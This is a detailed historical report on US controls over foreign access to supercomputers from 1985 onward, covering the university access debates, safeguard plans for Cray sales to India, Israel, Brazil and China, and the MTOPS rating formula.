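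In December, Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* gave a slightly different account, in which every contract contained the promise. The difference may not have mattered much, because Charles Herz, the foundation's general counsel, said the foundation would have to enforce any policy the President signed. A university could then comply, leave the programme or pay for its own computer. His colleague Arthur Kusinski thought that if a university paid for its own, the government could do little except deny or limit visas.

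### The meeting of 12 August

While the universities argued with the foundation, the interagency group on technology transfer was trying to agree on the national policy. William Schneider, the under secretary of state who chaired it, met with officials from fourteen agencies on 12 August 1985. According to the U.S. State Department record, he told them that the arrangement with Japan would hold only if the United States built a domestic system as its "functional equivalent". He pointed to the roughly three dozen visas that Japan had already refused.

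A working group had prepared an options paper for the meeting. The group counted 65 supercomputers in the United States, of which government installations had 29, private companies 30 and universities only 6, excluding the four new centres.

The State Department had already proposed a draft policy for the government's own machines. Federal centres would issue no passwords to "non-resident aliens" of the listed countries and would have no "conscious or direct ties" to those countries' networks. The phrase about networks reappears in the Commerce Department's safeguard conditions of 1996, so the domestic draft and the rules for foreign buyers probably had a common source. The draft was milder in one respect, because a Polish physicist who had settled permanently in the United States would presumably have kept his account, whereas the later rules for foreign owners were based on citizenship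 alone.

Nearly every agency at the meeting favoured a strict ban on access to government machines. The Energy Department and the White House science office objected that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts for restricting access "were not well developed". Someone replied that the Energy Department had actively helped negotiate the agreement with Japan. The department's doubt still deserves some weight, because it ran the nuclear weapons laboratories and knew as well as anyone what a weapon designer could do with a supercomputer. The National Security Agency offered a briefing, and Schneider agreed to wait until the doubters had visited Los Alamos.

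### Three policies for university and private machines

The working group set out three possible policies for computers that the government did not own: a complete ban, a ban with exceptions, and monitored access.

The government would enforce a complete ban by refusing visas or by adding a condition that barred the holder from using supercomputers. The working group thought this would give the most protection, affect few people and spare universities and companies the work of enforcement. Three of its six arguments for the ban were about consistency. A ban would match Japanese practice and the terms of foreign sales, set the example that importing governments should follow, and be consistent with export law. The arguments against it were that communist governments might retaliate against American scientists working in their countries, visitors would lose the chance to run harmless programs,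 and some academics would see an attack on their freedom. The FBI and the immigration service would also have more people to watch, and some might still gain access. Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon admitted that this would be difficult, but said that "the FBI follows them around now".

A ban with exceptions would have let the government admit scientists case by case. Universities would have liked it better, but officials would have had to review each application, and the centres would still have had much of the paperwork. The foundation's John Connolly wanted exceptions for people such as Chinese scholars, because the Reagan administration was treating China more favourably than the Soviet bloc. Bryen doubted that the government could administer exceptions meaningfully.

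Under monitored access, which the working group called "indirect access", someone at the centre would screen a foreign scientist's program before it ran. Joint work on basic science could continue, and the centres, and "hopefully" the government, would learn more about what the programs did. But screening would require a complicated bureaucracy, and diversion to military use would be more likely than under a ban. The centres' managers would also have to make the decisions, and would probably be uncomfortable with them. The most serious objection was diplomatic. The working group wrote that if scientists from the listed countries could readily get indirect access in the United States, it would be impossible to keep imposing full restrictions on foreign sales.

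The group chose none of the three at the meeting. A team led by the State Department would visit several universities and present a complete ban as the starting point for discussion, and the group would return to the question in September. The group agreed to treat the foundation's centres like private machines, so that a university with two supercomputers would not have to run them under two sets of rules. It left China's status vague, saying only that it would be handled "consistent with COCOM guidelines".

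### How much harm a visitor could do

Pentagon officials said they worried less about theft of the machines' design than about what a visitor might calculate. Sanger (1985), in *Curb on Campus Computers*, reported an example from Donald Goldstein, who directed trade security policy at the Defense Department. Soviet scientists had privately asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric disaster that a major nuclear explosion might cause. Goldstein saw an obvious overlap between such a study and the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target, so by his reasoning even openly published science could be suspect.

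Intelligence officials also feared that visitors would go home with the experience needed to overcome Soviet backwardness in computing. Monitoring would not have prevented this, because a visitor learns as much from a harmless program as from a forbidden one. But experts generally agreed that the Soviet Union had no supercomputers, so returning visitors would not yet have had a machine on which to use that experience.

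University scientists doubted that a Soviet visitor would do secret weapons work on an American supercomputer, since running an important military project there would reveal it, or that he could get enough time for a really large calculation. Officials had partly conceded the point by agreeing that monitoring would deter visitors, but the two sides disagreed about whether anyone was monitoring them. Michael Levine, a physicist at Carnegie-Mellon University, called it "laughable" that a university would allow unknown people unrestricted access for unknown purposes.

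The State Department's strongest fact was that such visitors had already used hundreds of hours of computer time. Its papers contain no breakdown of this figure by person, year, machine or subject, and no case in which a visitor ran a military program. Perhaps the National Security Agency had such cases for its briefing. It is hard to judge the risk from the total alone. Sixty-five computers running around the clock supply about 570,000 hours a year, so 300 hours would be about 0.05 per cent of one year's supply, but they could still have mattered if spent on a single problem.

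Kusinski thought people exaggerated the danger because they imagined thousands of hostile scientists with unlimited access. He said supercomputer time was so scarce and costly that foreign visitors got very little of it. According to *Controls on Sensitive Research* (Raloff, 1986), about 2,000 scientists and engineers from the Soviet bloc came to the United States on professional visits each year, and American intelligence agencies believed that many if not most of them probably tried to collect information for Soviet military industry. Few of these visitors can have had access to a supercomputer.

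To measure the problem, Connolly ran the names of 700 principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects, through State Department computers. He found two people whom the policy might exclude, both Czech citizens. He called it "at most" a 1 per cent problem and saw no sense in risking a valuable programme over it. The check probably missed the people the Pentagon had in mind, since visiting scholars and students rarely lead projects. The working group took the small number to mean that a ban would do little harm.

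On 27 September the foundation's director, Erich Bloch, wrote to Schneider to try to avert a ban, describing the precautions that the centres would take anyway. Staff would keep the computers in locked rooms and watch them around the clock. Only the manufacturers would hold the maintenance manuals. The centres would record each user's time to the millisecond and report it to the project's leader and the foundation. The foundation would make lists of users available to intelligence agencies. Most computer time would go to peer-reviewed research. Students from the Soviet bloc could have small amounts of time for coursework under faculty supervision, which Bloch thought no riskier than admitting them to study.

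Bloch conceded that an approved user might run an unapproved program, and he considered this a greater concern than break-ins. He expected colleagues to notice anyone who used too much computer time for the results he produced, and "loyal American scientists" to be especially alert when the user came from the Soviet bloc. His proposal resembled the later safeguard plans, except that it did not bar users by nationality. It would have caught large, careless misuse more easily than a small calculation by someone with a plausible project.

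### Academic freedom

Many academics objected to the restrictions regardless of how many people they affected. On 3 November the council of the American Physical Society accepted that the government could classify information essential to defence. But it called restricting access to unclassified university facilities "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom", and said that scientists must resist any attempt to dictate who could use them. According to Physics Today, no other professional society had yet spoken out.

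Universities also objected to enforcing restrictions on foreign scientists. In 1982 Stanford had refused to enforce State Department restrictions on Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, and had cancelled his visit. Stanford argued that if the government let someone into the country, it could not expect the university to follow him around. Robert Rosenzweig, president of the Association of American Universities, told Sanger that the country would do better to advance its own science than to keep others from "little morsels of corn that fall off the table".

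Some physicists disagreed with their society. In *Supercomputer access* (1986), an exchange of letters in Physics Today, Howard Greyber of the Defense Department demanded a vote of the members. He wrote that universities owed the public something in return for their tax exemptions and public money. He also reported that Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet scientist, had asked for a satellite link from an American supercomputer to the Soviet Union. But he did not mind if an American ran an interesting Soviet calculation, an arrangement close to the monitored access the working group had considered.

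Bryen argued that the United States should not let foreigners use equipment at home that it refused to sell them abroad. Robert Park, replying for the society, asked where this principle would stop, since it would also apply to hundreds of other university instruments that American firms could not ship to the listed countries, including machines that grow crystals for electronics. The Pentagon never fully answered this objection, insisting only that supercomputers were special. Park added that some in the Pentagon had doubts too. Donald Hicks, its head of research, had said publicly that he was sceptical of a ban without exceptions.

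### Remote terminals and rented time

Even a complete ban on campus would have been hard to enforce, because many users never came to the building. Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* reported that the four new machines were to serve a network of some 30 other schools. The working group had proposed voluntary guidelines for university and private centres, including physical security for every remote terminal. At the August meeting the National Science Foundation accepted the other guidelines but said there were too many terminals to guard. It suggested instead protecting the front-end computers, the smaller machines that receive users' jobs and pass them on to the supercomputer. The question went back to the working group.

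The foundation, a federal agency, was surely right in 1985 that it was impracticable for American universities to secure remote terminal rooms as heavily as the computer centre. In 1996 the Commerce Department could still require a foreign buyer to do so.

Both sides recognized that companies renting out computer time were a larger gap. The State Department counted two private supercomputers in the United States that were available to any customer. Physics Today named Boeing, United Computing and Digital Productions, a Hollywood company that leased out its Cray when it was not making film graphics. A commercial service might know little more about its customers than who paid the bill, whereas a university usually knew its visitors and what they worked on. The working group warned that investigators would find such customers particularly hard to monitor.

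Because companies also sold supercomputer time, a rule covering only campus machines looked arbitrary to the universities. Kusinski called the commercial access a loophole that any policy would have to close, and said that foreign citizens with foundation grants could probably buy time from these firms. Pamela Smith, an aide to Schneider, said that it "just wouldn't make sense" to control campus machines and leave commercial ones alone. But a rule that covered both would have had the government restricting American companies' business with their paying customers.

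### No general rule

During the dispute, President Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), dated 21 September. This directive covered the results of federally funded "fundamental research", the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, rather than access to supercomputers. It required the government to classify any such results that had to be controlled for national security. As Raloff quotes it, the directive also forbade restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified research, except where a statute allowed them. A university could have argued that running a program on a supercomputer is part of conducting research. Officials evidently did not think the directive settled the matter, because Schneider's group was still weighing visa limits in December.

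The question was still open in January 1987, when Physics Today's *Making waves* reported that a new panel under James Decker of the Energy Department was studying it. By then John Poindexter, the President's national security adviser, had issued a paper calling for controls on "sensitive" unclassified data in computer systems. Pentagon officials said the paper applied to the National Science Foundation, which now supported five university centres. The foundation answered that it no longer controlled the machines, because it had handed over ownership.

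The government seems never to have adopted a general ban for universities and private owners, and its later decisions about networks were also permissive. In January 1990 the Commerce Department told BITNET, a network linking more than 480 American universities and other institutions, that connecting it to the Soviet Union required no permission if all the equipment and software were foreign. In the letter, which Vulis (1990) reprinted in *SUEARN-L Digest 901223*, the department noted that BITNET users could exchange files and messages but could not log on to another computer. Its next step went further, because internet users can log on to distant machines. In June 1991 it authorized internet connections to the former Eastern bloc, and by September 1992 the National Science Foundation's network reached Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Estonia, according to the message *Status of connectivity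 to xSU by US Federal nets* (1992). The draft policy of 1985 would have forbidden such ties at federal supercomputer centres.

Individual centres later adopted rules on nationality. NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre, refused access to citizens of countries in the Commerce Department's fourth tier, which in October 2007 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The rule counted permanent residents of the United States as foreigners. The list did not include Russia or China, whose citizens had been the main worry in 1985.

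The National Science Foundation now restricts by affiliation who may use ACCESS, a programme through which researchers get time on supercomputers. Users must not be associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign entities (ACCESS, 2025). *House Panel Tells Group to End Chinese Access to Supercomputers* (Roy, 2026) reports that Representative John Moolenaar asked the foundation in January 2026 to revoke Chinese entities' access to the programme, because it let them remotely use the advanced chips that export controls were meant to deny them.

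## How safeguards worked on machines sold to India, Israel and other countries

By 1990 Cray Research had exported about 100 supercomputers to NATO allies and other developed countries, each with a safeguard plan. The count comes from Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, who argued in The Washington Post (1990) against selling to Brazil, India and Israel. None of the three had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Commerce Department also considered whether a country opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors, had a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, publicly supported non-proliferation, and generally cooperated on it. Milhollin judged that the three countries met none of these criteria. Few of the sales to allies and other developed countries received press coverage. Most of the public evidence about how safeguards worked concerns Brazil, India,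 Israel and China, because officials, companies and buyers argued publicly about those sales.

### India's weather computer

In 1985 President Reagan promised to sell India high-technology goods, and India asked for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while a less powerful computer needed more than 150 hours. More than six of the ten days would have passed before the less powerful computer finished.

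The United States and India were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. Washington wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspectors to arrive without warning, but India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. Some American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, and others feared that India would use the machine for weapons. In December 1986 the negotiators reached a tentative agreement. Its terms were secret, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that the United States was widely believed to have dropped both demands. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, but this gave it less leverage than it might have, because the United States and Japan had agreed in November on ground rules for competing for the sale. Washington soon complained that the Japanese were breaking those rules.

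India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 Washington approved only the single-processor X-MP/14, in a $20 million sale. Until then Cray had sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A member of the Indian parliament asked why the country was accepting an inferior computer. The minister K. Natwar Singh replied that Washington did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable", but that the two models had identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). If so, the United States gained fairly little from the refusal, because a program that could use both processors of the larger machine would have taken only roughly twice as long on the smaller one.

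India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), which owned the computer, records that it chose the Cray X-MP/14 in 1988 and that the computer was dedicated to the nation on 25 March 1989. This report uses that date because it comes from the owner and fits the 1987 approval. Other sources disagree. *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (Down To Earth, 1994) puts the purchase about 15 years before the article, which would be 1979, before Cray had this technology. *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* (Ahmed, 1997) says the computer was installed "nearly a decade ago" and gives a different model number.

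Jagdish Shukla, a meteorologist then at NASA, set the machine up. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*, an account of a talk about his memoir, describes a centre with high fences and several layers of guards with rifles. Only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room, and Shukla was the only person of Indian origin among them. This is hard to reconcile with the reported concession of 1986. The terms may have become stricter before the final agreement, or Washington may have let Indians run the forecasts from outside the room without access to the hardware. Shukla was also recalling events from decades earlier, but *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) likewise describes strict conditions and reports that the machine was under direct American security until 1994.

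They give no reason for the change that year. The threshold rose that February, which released many foreign buyers from their licence conditions and may explain the change. In January 1997, after the guards had gone, the manufacturer, Cray, was still maintaining the computer under the original deal. The weather centre was paying 25 million rupees a year for this, according to Ahmed. Cray said a replacement would cost slightly less than two years of such maintenance.

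The best evidence that the safeguards had any effect is an Indian complaint. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused. Auerbach's Washington Post report *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993) says that Cray officials cited the story as proof that safeguards worked. The officials were defending another sale at the time, but the Indian press had no wish to flatter them and presented the episode as "American highhandedness". Because the engineers seem to have asked openly, the story is good evidence that the centre refused a forbidden use when asked, but weaker evidence that it would have caught someone who hid a program's purpose.

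Milhollin opposed nearly all such exports, but he thought an audit of this machine would catch a hidden program too. *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990), a longer version of his article, describes the Indian Cray as a "single-user, single-use" computer. The weather service ran one program on it and fed it one kind of data, so any other program or data would stand out.

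### The cancelled sale and the Param

Cray's other Indian customer was the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where many departments would have shared the machine. Milhollin objected that researchers there were studying supersonic combustion and stresses on rocket bodies, and that India's first intermediate-range missile had used a rocket stage from the civilian space programme.

In December 1990 the White House press secretary announced that President Bush had approved several computer exports to Brazil, India and China on condition of "stringent safeguards" (Fitzwater 1990). Fitzwater did not name the buyers. The Bangalore sale was probably among the approved exports, because for the next two years the agencies argued mainly over how to keep the institute from diverting the computer to weapons work. In December 1992 India gave up on the purchase. Cray had already built the machine,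 its No. 1205. The following March, Auerbach found it in the company's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels off, being used to test spare parts. Its technology was eleven years old, and nobody else wanted it for $10 million.

India had by then spent about the same sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param. Its designers at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government-backed society, linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers to work on one problem together. The latest model in 1993 was supposedly 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. Params cost around $350,000.

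Such comparisons make the Param look better than it was, because such a machine reaches its top speed only if a program divides into many parts that rarely have to wait for one another. In about 1994 engineers tried to move the weather centre's forecasting program from the Cray to the Param. Lokesh Bhasin, who took part, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that the Param had still met its targets. Both men had a commercial interest, since Bhasin had left C-DAC for Cray's parent company. But the buyers' later choices favour Bhasin's account. By 1996 the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had its own parallel computers, wanted a Cray for high-speed work, and in 2001 the weather centre bought another Cray, according to NCMRWF.

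Sales figures for the Param also conflict. In 1993 Auerbach counted 14 buyers, at least five of them abroad, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. In 1996 Martin and Raghuram put total sales since 1991 at 30 machines, only four of them abroad. On either count, the Param was a minor competitor to Cray in the world market.

Both sides of the American debate used the Indian case to support their position. An official of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story", and Cray's Lisa Kjaer said that the government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Johnston (1998) reports in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that opponents of the exports considered the case a "straw man". They argued that the delay had held back India's secret nuclear work. They also argued that American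 firms had lost no market to foreign rivals, because India would not have needed to build a computer if it could have bought an equal one elsewhere.

The claim about delay is difficult to test, because nobody has said what India's weapon designers would have done with a computer in Bangalore, or whether they could have got past the safeguards. The commercial loss is certain but small. India also ended up with computers under no safeguards, which seems to be the more serious harm, though neither side stressed it. Its nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory built their own machines because the United States had ruled out using Crays for nuclear and space research, and Washington could not ask for the logs of those machines. A weapons programme might get more use from weaker machines without conditions than from a stronger one under safeguards.

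It is less clear how much of this followed from the controls, since India might have built computers anyway. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former senior planning official, even recalled in ThePrint that the start of work on the Param helped make the Americans willing to sell the weather Cray. The other reason he gave was that the Cray model was getting old.

Brazil responded to the same frustration by changing suppliers. Its trade negotiator, Paulo-Tarso Flecha de Lima, needed two years to arrange the purchase of a Cray in 1988. A year later Brazil bought its next supercomputer from Japan. *A Jobs-Seeking US Tries To Ease Trade Sanctions*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes his explanation for the switch: "we were fed up and exhausted". The joint controls with Japan were supposed to stop buyers from avoiding American conditions by buying there instead. Japan may have attached equal conditions,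 but Brazil evidently found the negotiation easier.

### Israel's universities

The Technion, Israel's leading technical university, began looking for a Cray in the late 1980s. Its American supporters set out to raise $3.5 million, and their fact sheet claimed that the machine would do in a month what took the university's own equipment more than eight years. Meanwhile, Technion scientists were travelling to supercomputer centres in the United States and West Germany, according to JTA's *U.S. Administration Contemplating Not Selling Supercomputer to Israel*. They could do so because Israelis were not restricted nationals. Refusing the Technion a machine therefore inconvenienced its scientists and deprived them of a great deal of computer time, but they could still use supercomputers abroad.

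The United States refused Cray a licence to sell to the Technion in 1989 because the university did research on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. A Pentagon-sponsored study had found in 1987 that the Technion was helping to design a re-entry vehicle, which protects a missile's warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The year of the refusal is slightly uncertain, because a State Department spokesman said late in 1989 that the government had made no decision, and Milhollin still described the sale as pending in April 1990, though Cray may have applied again after a first refusal. The Technion did not get its Cray, and in 1992 it bought two computers from Meiko Scientific that together reached supercomputer speed, according to iHLS's *American supercomuters used by Israel to advance its nuclear program*,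 an article on a security trade site.

In November 1994 the United States reversed its policy and approved nine computers for Israeli universities. The speeds come from the Wisconsin Project.

| Buyer | Computers approved, with speed in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| Tel Aviv University | IBM 6,796; Cray 5,225 |
| Weizmann Institute | Silicon Graphics 1,334; Cray 1,325; IBM 1,278 |
| Hebrew University | IBM 1,421 |
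| Bar-Ilan University | IBM 1,421; Silicon Graphics 1,071 |
| Technion | IBM 1,278 |

Only the two computers at Tel Aviv exceeded the threshold of 1,500 MTOPS. The larger Cray caused the most trouble because it was to serve the Inter-University Computation Center, a network that connected Israel's main universities. The Technion would be able to use it, five years after the refusal. Hebrew University would also be able to use it. According to the 1987 study, the university's physicists worked at a nuclear laboratory that was developing the kind of programs needed for hydrogen bombs.

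Five agencies argued over the sale for months. Commerce and State supported it, while the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency voted against it. When the dispute went to a higher committee, the Energy Department changed its mind and accepted the large Cray, but now opposed the smaller computers. It reasoned that a university scientist who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to be detected on a small machine in his own building than on a large shared one. The National Security Council finally approved the whole package.

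The Energy Department's argument had some merit, since the smaller machines were below the threshold and probably came with lighter supervision or none. But it was only a reason to prefer a shared computer to a private one, not evidence that anyone could supervise the shared computer well.

Cray said its staff could enter the centre at any time but would not watch the machine constantly, and could not disable it if Israel misused it. Committees of technical experts would oversee Israel's compliance with its promise. A spokesman said that if somebody ran a large and suspicious calculation, the American government would know and could ask the Israeli government for a copy. That request would go to a government that might have ordered the calculation itself.

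The company relied more on the argument that a weapon designer, needing secrecy, would not want to put his data and programs on a network open to students and foreign visitors. American university scientists had made a similar argument about Soviet visitors in 1985, but it is weaker for Israel. A Soviet visitor had to work in view of his American hosts, whereas an Israeli designer would be among colleagues in his own country, some of whom might hold the same security clearance. An American official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". He thought that skilled Israeli scientists could defeat them and that safeguards were "impossible with such wide access".

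In one earlier case, an insider's help with network access reportedly let outsiders get around much stronger protection, including guards and fences. Milhollin wrote in the Wisconsin Academy Review that a congressional investigation in October 1988 had found that two Israelis who were refused entry to Los Alamos used one of its Crays to work on a design for detonating a nuclear weapon, after a friendly technician let them connect by telephone line from his garage. Milhollin was arguing against sales to Israel and summarized the investigation only briefly.

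### Telling an aircraft from a missile

The official who spoke of a fig leaf also objected that the licence allowed Israel to design aircraft on the Cray, because the same airflow programs can be used to design missiles. Guards and passwords could not solve this problem. Milhollin noted that engineers had even used airflow modelling on the hull of a racing yacht that won the America's Cup.

Nuclear physics had a similar overlap. Hebrew University could legitimately study fusion, which some laboratories hope to use to generate electricity. Milhollin claimed that this research needs "exactly the same" programs as a hydrogen bomb, because both must track how hot matter flows and how radiation passes through it. That is probably too strong, since a weapon designer also needs particular data and shapes, which an expert might recognize. But the expert would have to look at the right computer run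 and know more about weapons than most people who are free to inspect foreign universities.

An inspector who recognized a missile in the calculations might still have been unable to do much about it. The Wisconsin Project described the calculations as nearly impossible to distinguish well enough "to support a diplomatic protest", which would take more evidence than private suspicion. Washington would have had to accuse a friendly government on the basis of a file of coordinates, and the university could have answered that the coordinates described a drone or a research rocket.

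The proposed sale to Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, raised the same difficulty. IBM wanted to sell it two vector processors, units that speed up repetitive arithmetic, for its existing computer. They cost only $400,000 but would have raised the computer to supercomputer speed. Embraer had an obvious civilian use for them, but it also had a stake in a company that was trying to turn a Brazilian space rocket into a missile. The Wisconsin Project's *Must the U.S. Give Brazil and Iraq the Bomb?* reported that Embraer exchanged staff with a neighbouring air force centre that was secretly enriching uranium. Milhollin added that both were helping Iraq with rockets. Senator Robert Kasten tried to stop the sale, and Tech Monitor reported that the Defense Department and the arms control agency also opposed it.

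Milhollin also argued that proper inspection would take several trips to Brazil a year, and that these would soon cost American taxpayers more than IBM earned from the sale. The cost of inspecting a computer does not fall with its price, so each cheaper generation of machines made supervision harder to justify.

The sales President Bush approved in December 1990 included computers for Brazil, but the announcement did not name the buyers, so it is unclear whether Embraer received its processors. The public record details the case against the sale but does not show how any safeguards worked afterwards.

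### The classified site and the Ben-Gurion accusation

In 1995 Cray applied to sell a computer of 2,625 MTOPS to Israel's Ministry of Defense. The intelligence services would use it to make and break codes, and the Pentagon was helping to pay for it. The site was secret and Americans could not enter. In October a group of experts from five agencies voted the application down. A Cray official said the machine would have gone "into a black hole". The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* cites an official familiar with the case, who said the government refused a sale to a country suspected of building nuclear weapons if nobody could safeguard the computer and the sale was not part of a joint government programme.

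A few months later the United States approved the sale. The buyer, site and computer were the same, but the government had raised the supercomputer threshold to 7,000 MTOPS, and machines below it did not need a safeguard plan. Officials could have defended the sale on its merits, since Israel was a close partner and codebreaking was a plausible use, but according to the Wisconsin Project they did not need to. They had refused the sale because, without access, nobody could check how the computer was used. The new definition removed the need to check, although nobody had found a way to do so.

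Israel also asked to double the speed of the universities' Cray to 10,425 MTOPS, above the new level, and to move the computation centre from Tel Aviv to Ben-Gurion University. The university had the country's only nuclear engineering department and was close to Dimona, the site of Israel's plutonium-producing reactor.

In 1997 the American government accused Ben-Gurion University of breaking the agreement on its supercomputer by using it for nuclear research. Times Higher Education's *Accusation of nuclear arms link hits Israel* (1997) suggests the charge was prompted by intelligence about joint work with the Dimona centre. The university had appeared on a published list of foreign organisations to which American firms could not sell certain goods without a special licence. The university's president denied that it did any research that might lead to weapons. Its vice-president said the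 work on the supercomputer was open to the public and the machine had its own website.

The basic facts of the case are uncertain. Times Higher Education reported that the Cray arrived at Ben-Gurion University in late 1995, but in spring 1996 the Wisconsin Project reported that the universities' Cray was still in Tel Aviv, awaiting permission to move it. These may have been two different machines, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The United States published no evidence for its allegation of nuclear research, and the university denied only weapons work, which is a narrower category.

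If the accusation was true, the safeguards failed to prevent the misuse, but it counts in their favor that someone noticed it and the university was penalized. However, the report credits intelligence with the discovery and mentions no log, committee or Cray employee, and a safeguard plan is of little use if the government has to learn of violations from its spies.

### Weather centres and shared networks

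These accounts come from a manufacturer that wanted to sell, a campaigner who wanted to stop it, officials who had lost a vote, and buyers who resented the terms. None is based on the computers' logs or an auditor's findings. The few cases are enough to establish that a buyer abandoned a purchase during a quarrel over safeguards, and that a site Americans could not enter received a machine. They cannot be used to estimate how often the computers were misused, because neither a successful secret calculation nor a safeguard plan that worked for years at one of the hundred sites in allied countries would have made the news.

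The cases do support Milhollin's distinction between types of site. His examples of computers that were easy to audit were the one at the Indian weather service and an IBM machine in Brazil that processed only seismic data for oil exploration. The Brazilian machine was probably the one that Freitas, of the state oil company Petrobras, described in a technical paper. An inspector at such a site needs to know what one program looks like and can treat everything else as suspect. At a university, hundreds of people run programs that change every week, and unfamiliar work is normal. The Indian weather centre could turn the missile engineers away because they had no legitimate reason to be there, but the licence for the Israeli centre allowed users such as aeronautical engineers.

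But a site kept to a single purpose only as long as somebody enforced it. *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994), a declassified intelligence report from the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, found that nuclear weapons work had been done on a Galaxy-II computer at China's national weather centre in Beijing. The machine was Chinese-built, so no American safeguards applied to it, and the analysts rated it at only 400 to 500 MTOPS. Forecasting took at least four to six hours a day, which could have left many hours for other users. India's forecasts took five hours, which would have left a similar amount of time.

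The analysts thought the weapon scientists were most likely testing their programs before their own Galaxy-II arrived in November 1994, as American designers often did with a new model. Real design work was less likely but possible. Foreigners at the fairly open weather centre might have noticed, but the scientists could have judged the risk acceptable. The case is direct evidence against the view that secrecy would keep weapon designers off open networks, at least for short tests.

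The finding mattered because the United States was also selling China computers for weather analysis. In 1993 it had approved an $8 million Cray, according to Stanford's *Current Risks*, a student project on export controls. The intelligence analysts warned that a Cray at the Beijing centre would be far more useful to the weapon scientists than the Galaxy-II, and that safeguards "could detect but not prevent" its diversion. Detection required access to the machine's records, and the visits China later allowed could confirm a computer's location but not its use, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999).

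The Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray SV1 a couple of years after the city's return to China, and the United States relied on restricting access to it. According to Tech Monitor, closed-circuit cameras monitored the computer around the clock from the other side of a glass wall, and only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior scientific officer in weather forecasting, was not one of them, and said he could see the machine but not touch it. He also thought that a computer able to model the atmosphere could model anything, including a nuclear bomb.

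## How MTOPS measured a computer and how the threshold rose

The speed of a computer first determined whether its buyer had to accept guards, logs and inspections. From 1991 to 2006 the United States expressed that speed as composite theoretical performance (CTP), which the manufacturer calculated from the computer's design and stated in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer rated below the threshold for the buyer's country needed no safeguard plan. The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002, mainly because ordinary computers kept becoming fast enough to reach it.

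### From a list of names to a formula

In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed replacing its list of named models with a public threshold of 160 million floating-point operations a second. Goodman and colleagues identify that figure as the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a machine of the mid-1970s. The federal panel of 1983 had put the Cray-1's peak at about 100 million, so a computer's rated speed depended on how its operations were counted.

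Manufacturers thought the proposed threshold of 160 million was too low. Commerce responded in January 1990 with its proposal for three thresholds and promised to review them every year. Neither proposal became final, because the United States was about to renegotiate its arrangement with Japan.

Meanwhile CoCom had reformed its controls, and in June 1990 it adopted CTP. The new measure counted whole-number arithmetic as well as floating-point operations, adjusted for the length of the numbers, and could rate both small and large computers. Commerce published the formula on 6 February 1992. Goodman and colleagues treat one MTOPS as roughly equal to one million floating-point operations a second.

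### Calculating a rating

*Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American export control list as it stood in late 2001, sets out the calculation in three steps.

The manufacturer first finds the rate, R, of each "computing element", which is usually one arithmetic unit. If the unit takes t microseconds to do a floating-point addition or multiplication, whichever is faster, then R = 1/t. Whole-number additions count for a third as much, so their rate is R = 1/(3t).

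The second step adjusts the rate for word length, WL, the number of bits in the numbers the unit handles. The result is the unit's theoretical performance, TP:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, the usual length in scientific work, and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. If a unit can work with several lengths, the highest result counts.

In the third step the manufacturer adds up all the units that can work at the same time, starting with the fastest. Every unit after the first counts at a discount, C:

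CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

If the units share memory, each C is 0.75.

Suppose a processor runs at 200 million cycles a second and completes one 64-bit floating-point operation in each cycle. Each cycle lasts 0.005 microseconds, so R is 1/0.005, or 200. L is 1, so the processor's rating is 200 MTOPS, just above the 1991 threshold. The table covers larger machines built from the same parts.

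| Invented computer | Calculation | Rating in MTOPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One processor | 200 | 200 |
| One processor that can add and multiply in the same cycle, which counts as two units | 200 + 0.75 × 200 | 350 |
| Four of the simple processors, sharing memory | 200 + 3 × 0.75 × 200 | 650 |
| Ten of the simple processors, sharing memory | 200 + 9 × 0.75 × 200 | 1,550 |
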